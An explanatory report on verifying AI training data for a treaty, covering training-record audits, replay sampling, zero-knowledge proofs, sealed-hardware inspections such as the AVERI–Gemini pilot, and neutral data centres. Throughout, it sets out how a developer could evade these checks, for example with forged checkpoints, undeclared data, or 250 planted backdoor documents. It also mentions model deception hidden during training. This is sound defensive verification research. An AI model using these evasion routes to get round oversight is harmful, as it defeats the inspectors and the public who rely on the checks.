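The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) found that the centre could not reliably confirm that the source code it inspected was the code used to build Huawei's products. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code. It sent the code for all products again by December 2017, and every new package contained more than the old one. The build process was not repeatable either. After a great deal of work, Huawei and the centre could rebuild one of four test products. The board gave only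 "limited assurance" that Britain had contained the risks, and expected repeatable builds for all products by mid-2020.

A year later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* recorded "no material progress". No British operator had been able to install the one rebuilt product, because it depended on software versions that their networks could not support. The centre had not finished checking the other three. Its staff traced the problems to Huawei's disorderly build process, in which machines still held files from earlier builds and some outdated tools gave different output each time. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. An honest AI developer with careless records could likewise fail to prove what data it had trained on.

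Huawei (2019) replied that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in its technology. That overstated the report's findings, because the centre could not confirm that the code it had read was the code in use. Reading the code was still worthwhile, since in 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The board also noted that proving a link between source code and binary would not make the code well written or secure.

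The board's 2020 report still offered only limited assurance, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) found progress on matching code to binaries during 2020, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. By then the government had ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new American sanctions threatened Huawei's chip supply.

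The weights of an AI model are even harder to read than a binary, and repeating the training costs far more than rebuilding software. Repeating the example run would take another four weeks and $100,000, and it would not give exactly the same weights, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Inspectors therefore need a test that repeats only a small part of the training and tolerates small differences.

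### Checking a training record

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud named the problem "proof of training data" and proposed several tests for it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer keeps a training record containing the data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, and checkpoints of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors then test whether training on that data could have produced those checkpoints.

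Saving a checkpoint after every 2 billion tokens would divide the example run into 1,000 segments. The saved weights would take up about 10 terabytes, slightly more than the data.

A dishonest developer might try to construct a false record that ends in the right weights. Choi and colleagues make this much harder by not letting the developer choose the starting weights or the order of the data. The developer hashes every item of data, joins the hashes and one extra number, and hashes the result. This gives a random seed, a number that a public program uses to generate the starting weights and the order. If the developer later changes any of the data, the seed and the whole order change. Inspectors can recalculate the seed from the hashes without the data.

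This would fit the draft agreement well, because inspectors could collect the hashes when they reviewed the data and calculate the seed before approving the run. Choi and colleagues let the developer pick the extra number so that the developer can try several runs on the same data, but inspectors could pick the number instead.

The most direct test is to re-run a segment. Inspectors start from one checkpoint, train on the data declared for that segment, and measure how far the result is from the next checkpoint. They allow a small difference for rounding. Re-running one segment of the example run would take the 64 chips about 39 minutes and cost about $100, so inspectors could afford to re-run a few dozen segments but not all 1,000.

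To decide which segments deserve this, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers the text it has just learned from. They measure this with the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts a passage:

memorisation = average loss on passages kept out of training − loss on this passage

Suppose a model's average loss on the unused passages is 3.0. If its loss on another passage is 3.0 before training on it, 2.8 just afterwards and 2.95 much later, then memorisation, the difference between the two losses, rises from 0 to 0.2 and falls back to 0.05. These numbers are invented, but in experiments memorisation was also highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on a passage, and then slowly declined. A checkpoint that shows no such peak for its declared data was probably not trained on that data.

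They tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model, which they trained from scratch on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

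The results for GPT-2 depended on the kind of cheating:

| Kind of cheating | Result |
|---|---|
| Joining the records of two different runs to hide the start of one | Caught by a sudden jump in the weights and by missing traces of earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints | Caught by the memorisation test |
| Leaving out 5, 50 or 95% of a segment's declared data | Flagged at all three levels, for inspectors to confirm by re-running |
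| Adding a large amount of undeclared data to one segment | Missed by the memorisation test, but visible as a jump in the weights and confirmed by re-running |
| Adding a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments | Not caught |

The memorisation test misses undeclared additions to the training data because inspectors can measure only how well a model remembers text they have. In the tests of large additions, the undeclared material was either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent computer code.

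If inspectors test 1 per cent of the data, the new tests cost 1.3 per cent as much as the training. For the example run, they would cost about $1,400 and take less than nine hours on the same chips. Re-running any segments would cost extra.

Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure. They acknowledge that the tests cannot detect a planted backdoor or a few copyrighted works. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor, which would be far too few for these tests to detect.

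The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the data must exist before the seed can be calculated from it. Choi and colleagues can extend the method to data that arrives in large batches by calculating a new seed for each batch, but only if the developer has the whole batch before training on it.

Inspectors need the data, the weights, the code, and hardware that can repeat part of the training run. Choi and colleagues assume that the inspectors will keep all this secret, but a developer would not assume that of officials from a rival state. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust and letting the inspectors take away only hashes.

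### Signing every step during the run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that writes the record while the model trains, so that inspectors do not have to reconstruct events from occasional checkpoints. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program updates the weights. The recording program makes an entry for every step.

Each entry contains fingerprints of the batch, the weights before and after the step, and the optimizer state (the running averages that help determine the next update). It also contains the fingerprint of the previous entry, as in the tamper-evident log described earlier. The recording program signs each entry with a secret key that it uses only once.

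Fingerprinting billions of weights at every step would normally be slow. Liu and Sharma first use a fixed set of random multipliers to combine the weights into a much smaller table of numbers, then hash that table. Changing only a few weights always alters the table, so any change that leaves it the same must affect many weights. Inspectors are then more likely to find the change when they compare individual weights at random.

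After the program has fixed an entry, it calculates a random number from the entry to decide whether to replay the step. The developer cannot predict which steps the program will replay. To replay a step, the program repeats it with the declared data and code and compares the result with the entry. In the tests, it replayed 1 per cent of steps. The program also measures the size of the training code, because a developer could otherwise hide a dataset in it.

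Inspectors can check that a developer used a particular passage in a finished run (an inclusion query) or that it left the passage out (an exclusion query). For both, the recording program calculates a fingerprint of every token sequence of a set length in every batch, and inspectors search for the fingerprints of their passage. The search finds only exact wording. It could show that a known nerve agent recipe was in the data, but it would miss a paraphrase or translation, which would have different fingerprints.

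A developer may drop files from its training run so that nobody has to read them. Inspectors could use exclusion queries to check that every recorded batch came from the remaining files, without seeing the dropped ones.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters trained on two H100 chips, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. The same overhead would add about five days and $20,000 to the example run, but this is an extrapolation, since the example model is more than twice as large and would use 64 chips.

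When 1 per cent of steps were replayed, the system almost always detected data that the researchers had secretly swapped, added or removed in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to influence a model. It caught additions much more reliably than the memorisation test, because a replay does not require inspectors to guess what the developer added. However, the researchers spread the false data evenly over the run, and detection depends heavily on the number of affected steps.

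### How many false steps escape

Suppose the program replays each step with probability *p*, and a replay always exposes a false step. The chance that *k* false steps all escape is:

(1 − *p*)^*k*

| False steps | All escape if 1% of steps are replayed | All escape if 10% are replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 250 | 8% | Practically never |
| 500 | 0.7% | Practically never |

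With 4 million tokens per step, the example run would have 500,000 steps. A hundred false steps would be only 0.02 per cent of the run but could contain 400,000 documents. Replaying 1 per cent of steps is therefore good at exposing a large undeclared dataset but much less reliable for a small one. If 250 planted documents affected 250 different steps, the replay would miss all of those steps 8 per cent of the time, and more often if the documents affected fewer steps.

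If only 10 steps were false, the program would have to replay 26 per cent of all steps to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. For the example run, the extra computation would cost about $27,000. An oversight body could reasonably ask for this level of replay when the subject is dangerous and accept 1 per cent for an ordinary medical model.

The calculation gives a higher chance of detection than Liu and Sharma's mathematical proof guarantees. If a developer found false weights with the same fingerprint as the true ones, a replay would directly compare only one weight, chosen at random, so the guaranteed chance of detection would be far below 1 per cent a step. The researchers tried to produce such weights for a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint exposed every attempt they reported, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a proof.

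The odds also assume that a developer gets only one attempt. If it could abandon a run whenever a replay exposed a false step and start again, it would eventually get a run that passed. Liu and Sharma therefore register each attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure. Under a treaty, the developer would already have reported the run, so registration would be easy. But long runs often stop because a chip fails, so the oversight body would need a rule for resuming an honest run from its last signed entry.

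### What inspectors must trust and hold

The system's main weakness is that the recording program runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and secret keys, and assume that the developer cannot extract, alter or imitate them. They gave the software to an AI agent, which tried for eight hours to forge a convincing record and failed, but they did not commission a full professional security audit.

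Disguising the recording program may be enough for the public leaderboard of research models that the researchers built, but it is not enough against a government that could have a team of specialists spend a year trying to defeat it. A cryptographic proof that the program had run correctly could replace the disguise, but the researchers chose the disguise because it is faster. Trusted hardware could also protect the program.

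Inspectors need the signed record, the starting weights and optimizer state, a fingerprint of the training code, and the final weights. They can check each entry in the record as it arrives, using one core of an ordinary processor, so they do not need to store the whole record. To test both kinds of claim fully, they also need the training data. Without it, the system can still protect against undeclared data, but not against a developer that falsely claims to have left something out.

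For the example run, inspectors could generate the starting weights themselves from the seed. A developer that started from an existing model would have to hand that model over, and the training record would not show how it had been trained. The final weights of the hospital's model might contain memorised patient records, so inspectors should compare the weights with the training record at the facility instead of taking them away.

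Recording each batch as it is used also suits reinforcement learning better than a seed fixed in advance. The record could include the model's attempts at its tasks, although Liu and Sharma did not test this. It would show which attempts the developer trained on, but not that its own model had written them. If a stronger model had written them, the run would be distillation. Inspectors could test for this by regenerating some of the attempts from a checkpoint with the same random seed and comparing the text.

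### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer could use one to show that it had trained on the data it committed to, and inspectors could check the proof without receiving the data or the weights. They would not have to rely on a disguised program or a chip's maker. *zkDL* (2023) claimed the first such proof for training deep neural networks. Liu and Sharma report that it took just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters.

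Proofs for much larger models now exist but are still slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes 122 to 249 seconds on a single data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Another system they review needs 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four chips, and inspectors can check its proofs in less than a fifth of a second. Both systems use LoRA instead of training every weight.

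If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as training, proving the example run would take its 64 chips about 74 years, or cost about $100 million on enough chips to finish sooner. Both figures could be higher because the example run trains every weight. A developer might accept the cost of proving a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but not 500,000 steps of pre-training.

One reason for the delay is that AI chips are fast because they use short, approximate numbers, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers that can be 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate result, not only the weights. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fitted on one chip only because the program processed the model's layers one at a time.

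Xia and colleagues expect better hardware and proof methods to reduce the cost. Liu and Sharma also cite a 2026 proposal by Pierre Peigné, Ky Nguyen and Paul Wang, who claim in its title that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible. Liu and Sharma describe the proposal as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

Another kind of proof takes less computation and tests only the finished model. Xia and colleagues describe one that shows a model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor has chosen. The parts it covers took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the time does not grow with the length of training. But many datasets could lead to the same score, so treaty inspectors would learn little about the data from this proof.

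A proof can also cover rules about the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the developer uses a sample the policy does not allow, skips or reorders updates, changes the declared settings, or exceeds a quota. The proof reveals fingerprints, the quotas and whether the developer followed the policy, but not the samples. The hospital group could use such a proof to show that it had trained only on approved files. Any per-source quota would have to be loose, because a tight one would reveal the data mixture.

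*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs generally expose the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the person who checks a proof has to know which calculation it covers. The draft agreement already requires developers to report their training code, so inspectors would learn little more from the proof. A developer would still want to keep it from competitors.

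In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved, in a standard theoretical model, that no zero-knowledge method can cover all calculations that depend on an outside source, such as a person's judgement or a laboratory experiment. This holds even if both sides have much more time than the calculation takes. This limit does not apply if the source digitally signs each answer.

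For an inspection, the outside source could be a chemist who decides whether each flagged document is a usable recipe for a nerve agent. If the chemist signed each verdict, the developer could prove that every flagged document had a signed "harmless" verdict without showing the documents to the inspectors. The chemist would still have to read the documents, and both governments would have to trust the chemist.

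### What remains for a reader

The three methods would answer different questions about the example run. For the zero-knowledge column, the table assumes that somebody has paid to prove every step:

| Question | Proof of training data | Training Witnesses | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer go through the data 17 times instead of once? | Probably, from the record and re-run segments | Yes, because every step has an entry | Yes |
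| Did it secretly add 1% more data? | Not tested at this size | Very probably | Yes |
| Did it secretly add 250 documents? | No | Depends on how many steps they affect | Yes |
| Did it use a particular declared document? | Only as a statistical estimate | Yes, by exact wording | Yes, if the proof covers that claim |
| Is a declared document dangerous? | No | No | Only under a rule a program can apply, or with a signed judgement |

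Each method links a dataset to a particular set of weights, so none can show that the developer has no other model. Inspectors also have to confirm that these are the weights the developer goes on to use, and they need chip records to rule out a second, undeclared run.

A higher replay rate helps inspectors catch small undeclared additions, but finding problems in declared data takes more reading. A developer could declare 2 billion documents, 250 of which plant a backdoor, and then prove honestly that it trained on all of them. It could do the same with model-written answers that carry a bias no reader can see. The proof would only assure inspectors that they were examining the right files, so they would still have to read their 30,000 random documents from each source, run their searches and test the finished model.

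## Checks run inside sealed hardware

A proof of training still leaves people with data to read, but a program can do much of that reading. If the program runs in a sealed part of a processor, inspectors can check the data without seeing it, and the developer can't see what they are searching for. In August 2026, Google and an auditor called AVERI announced that they had used this method to test an AI model. They did not use it to examine training data, which would be harder.

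### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Arms control experts had a similar idea long before AI inspections. An inspector could measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. But a detailed measurement reveals how the warhead works, which no owner will allow.

Weapons laboratories therefore designed information barriers, which are closed cases containing a radiation detector and a small computer. The computer compares the measurement with agreed criteria, such as whether the object contains more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium. It lights a green lamp for a pass or a red one for a fail, and shows nothing else. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, but never put one into use.

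Both sides have to trust the device. The inspector worries that it shows green for everything, and the owner worries that it secretly stores the measurement. Once the device has been near a warhead, the owner won't let the inspector take it away and open it. One solution is to build ten identical devices and let the inspector choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the owner had rigged one of the ten, the inspector would find it nine times out of ten.

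### How a sealed processor identifies its software

Confidential computing comes from the cloud industry, where customers run programs on other companies' machines. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest machine owner could read the customer's data, or run a different program and send back false results. A sealed part of a processor, called an enclave, makes both much harder.

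The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The machine's owner can open the case and read the memory, but will find only encrypted data.

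Attestation identifies the software. As the machine starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software before running that layer. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints and a random number that the user has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report. The user compares the fingerprints with those of the expected software and sends data only if they all match.

A matching fingerprint helps only if the user knows what the software does. Ideally, its source code is public and its build is repeatable, so that anyone can build the same file and get the same fingerprint. Huawei's build was not repeatable. Even when a build is repeatable and its source is public, users have to trust the chip maker for the lowest layers, because chip makers keep that code secret.

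Two parties can use one enclave to compare secrets. Trask and colleagues give the classic example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program, use attestation to check that the enclave is running it, and enter their balances. The program outputs only who has more money, then deletes everything else.

### The Gemini pilot

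AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. It wanted to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on questions no model had processed. Test questions that a developer sees can end up in its training data and inflate later scores. Google did not want to hand over the model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present the enclave as a way to avoid exposing either the questions or the weights.

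The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. They covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip and an Intel processor in Confidential Space, Google Cloud's service for sealed computing. Software called PySyft, from the non-profit OpenMined, collected each side's encrypted material and ran code only after both sides had approved it.

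| | Could Google see it? | Could AVERI see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Test questions | No | Yes |
| Model's answers | No | Yes |
| Code that ran the model | Yes | Only in part |
| Results | In a confidential report from AVERI | Yes |

AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, and nobody published a score, according to MINT's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model separately with its own questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

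Trask and colleagues do not give a price. They put the slowdown from encryption at less than 5 per cent, a figure taken from a 2023 Nvidia blog post rather than from the pilot. At the rent assumed earlier, one H100 costs $60 a day. AVERI took no payment. The pilot mainly required people's time, because the parties had to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, used an old public model and five rows of a public dataset, and the computation took just over a minute.

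The pilot fell short of its own design. Under the design, Google could black out secret parts of its code if a program confirmed that those parts used only approved functions, none of which could send data out of the enclave. But Google's model relied on proprietary functions that were too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the approved list.

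Outsiders also could not reproduce Confidential Space's operating system builds, because each build uses a private signing key. Google had published the source code, and outsiders had validated the build process, but neither gives as much assurance as rebuilding the file and comparing fingerprints.

Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave protects a customer as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire, but here the cloud provider also owned the model under test. AVERI therefore had to trust Google not to access the questions. An inspector from a rival state could not accept this arrangement, though cooperative partners can.

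The attestation problem may be the easiest to fix. NCC Group's *Public Report*, on a security review that Google commissioned in 2025, describes a version of Confidential Space that works with Intel's separate verification service. Using that version would reduce reliance on Google but increase reliance on Intel, which also makes the processor.

### Putting training data in the enclave

For a data inspection, the developer would load its training data instead of a model, and the inspectors would load searches instead of test questions. Hiding the searches would keep the developer from learning what the inspectors suspect, which an ordinary access log could reveal.

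The results of a training data check would need much tighter limits. AVERI could read every answer Gemini gave, but a program allowed to return any text it found in a dataset could return the whole dataset. Google's list of approved functions would not prevent this, because it stops code from sending data elsewhere but does not control what the final result contains.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors can ask enough questions. Inspectors could find the percentage of computer code in a dataset with seven questions, by halving the range each time. With forty-nine, they could identify a mixture of twelve sources from the 5 × 10^14 possibilities calculated earlier. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions and the number of runs beforehand. Inspectors could keep their list of search phrases secret, but the developer should be able to read the program that turns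 the matches into an answer.

The data is also much larger than anything in the pilot, which used one chip. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many chips as their next step. The enclave can confirm that the files match the developer's fingerprints, but inspectors still need to replay training steps to confirm that the model was trained on those files.

### Chips that rival states could trust

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines what changes when the two sides are rival states. The essay came out of a MIRI fellowship but gives the author's own views. Chip makers designed enclaves mainly to keep out dishonest administrators at the companies that run the machines, but a government could open the machine, pressure the chip maker and use its intelligence services.

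Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by intercepting the connection to memory, changing the processor's voltage, and exploiting the way processors predict their next instructions. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws. But Nvidia did not design the sealed mode in the H100's generation of chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

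A deeper problem is that the manufacturer certifies the keys. Anyone who controls that process could forge a valid attestation for any program without having the chip. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so a Chinese inspector could not rule out that the US government had obtained a forged attestation. Taking apart nine out of ten chips, as with the warhead devices, would not help, because the chips could be sound.

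If the two sides ran the same check on both American and Chinese chips, someone would have to rig both to produce a false result. But the data would be less safe, because a hidden flaw in either chip could leak it. Gloria Z sees more promise in open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which anyone can examine, although the factories that make the chips remain hard to inspect.

### A data centre that both sides verify

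In a July 2025 report from Oxford, Harack and colleagues propose physically protecting the sealed chips by housing them in a data centre on neutral territory that both sides would inspect, guard and monitor. A hidden flaw in a chip is much less dangerous if both sides control every cable leaving the building.

Under this plan, a developer trains its model in its own data centre, where the hardware produces fingerprints of the data, code and weights used. Both sides receive the fingerprints. The developer later sends the encrypted material to the neutral centre, where an enclave checks that it matches the fingerprints. The enclave then runs the agreed tests, including secret ones from the inspecting side, and releases only the results. The centre then deletes the data in a way both sides can verify.

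The fingerprints could come from the sealed mode of existing AI chips or from separate devices that record all traffic on the network. Separate devices have an advantage between rivals because they do not need the most advanced chips, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think it is infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished AI chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy the chip.

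They estimate that such devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features in AI chips would take several years to design and spread. They judge that states could not yet verify detailed rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort, and possibly sooner. Some of the rules they consider would need major investment in equipment, and they leave open the cost of installing the network devices widely.

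The plan could also penalize refusal. The hardware could lock a finished model with two keys, one held by each side, until the developer had passed the checks. A developer that stopped cooperating would lose the use of a model it had already paid for. However, an inspecting state could withhold its key to delay a competitor, much as it could withhold a signature under the November draft. Harack and colleagues mention adding neutral keyholders. That abuse would be harder if a neutral keyholder could release the model in place of the inspecting state.

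If an automated test gave an unclear result, people could examine parts of the data inside the neutral centre and send out a single yes or no for each judgement. Because these readers would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for governments or leading AI companies for several years. For extreme cases, they consider having readers live in isolation for years, but expect this to be unworkable in most situations. They also doubt that a person examining a very large dataset could learn much that the software had missed.

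Sending the hospital group's patient records to a neutral country might break privacy law. The sealed machine could instead go to the hospital's training facility, where staff from both sides would guard it. The hospital would then have physical access to the machine, but it is much less likely than a government to have the skills to break into it.

### The case for checking only the computing

A treaty might avoid most of these difficulties by checking how much computing a country does instead of inspecting its data. The draft's thresholds are in FLOP, and inspectors can count AI chips because they are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. In March 2026, MIRI summarized a paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart on how rival states could verify the use of these chips.

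Data centres could keep logs of what their chips did, and inspectors could have some of that work repeated on hardware both sides trust. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic from outside. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so limiting those connections would make such runs harder. A small, secure computer attached to each AI chip could monitor the chip. Most of these methods do not require anyone to read the data, although a machine that repeats logged work still has to process it.

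Data inspections can also miss influences that no reader can see and small numbers of planted documents. A developer could reasonably object to risking exposure of its data mixture for such a weak test. If the purpose is to stop runs above 10^24 FLOP, measuring the computation used is a more direct check.

MIRI acknowledges that these indirect methods are hard to secure against a determined cheat, especially as algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites. Enclaves alone do not solve this problem, because an operator can start a second one on the same machine without the first detecting it. Gloria Z calculates that if 1 per cent of a 10,000-chip data centre went unmonitored, those 100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days. At the same speed, they could finish the example run in a week.

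More importantly, the amount of computing does not show what the developer taught the model. The hospital group could train a model on medical records, while another developer trained one of the same size on tasks in automating AI research. If both used the same number of tokens, the FLOP count would be identical and the power use could look much the same. A log of chip activity would not reveal the difference, so a person or program would have to examine the data.

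When the oversight body decides whether to approve a training run, there is no model to test yet. Testing the finished model, as AVERI did, would reveal some of what it had learned, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that troubling behaviour can appear during training and be hidden or trained away before the end. According to MINT, Apollo called in July 2026 for outsiders to examine training data and intermediate versions of models as well as finished ones.

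A treaty that banned only very large training runs could therefore rely on computing checks, if they covered enough chips. The draft agreement also requires approval for smaller runs, partly to find out whether anyone is training a model for a dangerous task, which can't be done without reading the data.

### An automated check of the example run

Suppose the Canadian hospital group must run its 8 terabytes of data through a sealed machine with eight H100 chips. The program on the machine can return only "within the rules" or "refer to inspectors". Both sides have read its code, and the inspectors have added a secret list of phrases.

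The program first compares the 8,000 files with the fingerprints that the hospital group submitted. It also checks that the token count matches the declared FLOP for a single pass through the data, and searches for the secret phrases. It can do all this in one nine-hour read of the disk. A two-answer result works well for these questions because each has a definite answer.

Finding dangerous content regardless of its wording requires a model that can interpret text. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) discusses using trusted models for privacy problems that cryptography cannot yet solve in practice. *Auditor in a box* proposes putting an open-source language model in an enclave as an auditor. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a working prototype on an H100, with a separate 8-billion-parameter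 model as a monitor. One test of the prototype used 250 documents, whereas the hospital group has 2 billion.

An 8-billion-parameter model running on eight chips would need nearly four months to process all 2 billion documents. The 100-million-parameter classifier described earlier could process them in about a day and a half, and the larger model would then need about three hours to check the classifier's 2 million false alarms. The two steps together would cost about $750 in chip rental.

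If the larger model also wrongly flagged one document in a thousand, it would still flag about 2,000 harmless documents. Referring every dataset with a flagged document would therefore mean referring every dataset of this size, even harmless ones. For a harmless dataset to have an even chance of passing, the two models together could wrongly flag only about one document in 3 billion. Allowing a few thousand flagged documents would let harmless datasets pass, but a dataset containing 250 planted documents could pass too.

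People could read the remaining 2,000 documents in about 100 hours. The pair of doctors suggested earlier, one from each side, could read any patients' records among them. If the readers cleared every document, the machine would release the result "within the rules".

The hospital group could also avoid having documents read by dropping all 2 million that the classifier flagged, which make up only 0.1 per cent of its data. It would know which documents were dropped, but nearly all of them would be false alarms, so it would learn little about what the inspectors were looking for. A dishonest developer could still study the dropped documents and reword its material to pass next time, so inspectors would need to change the classifier between runs. If the classifier mostly flagged records of poisoning cases, the hospital group might need those records to train a useful medical model, and would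 then have to let the doctors read them.
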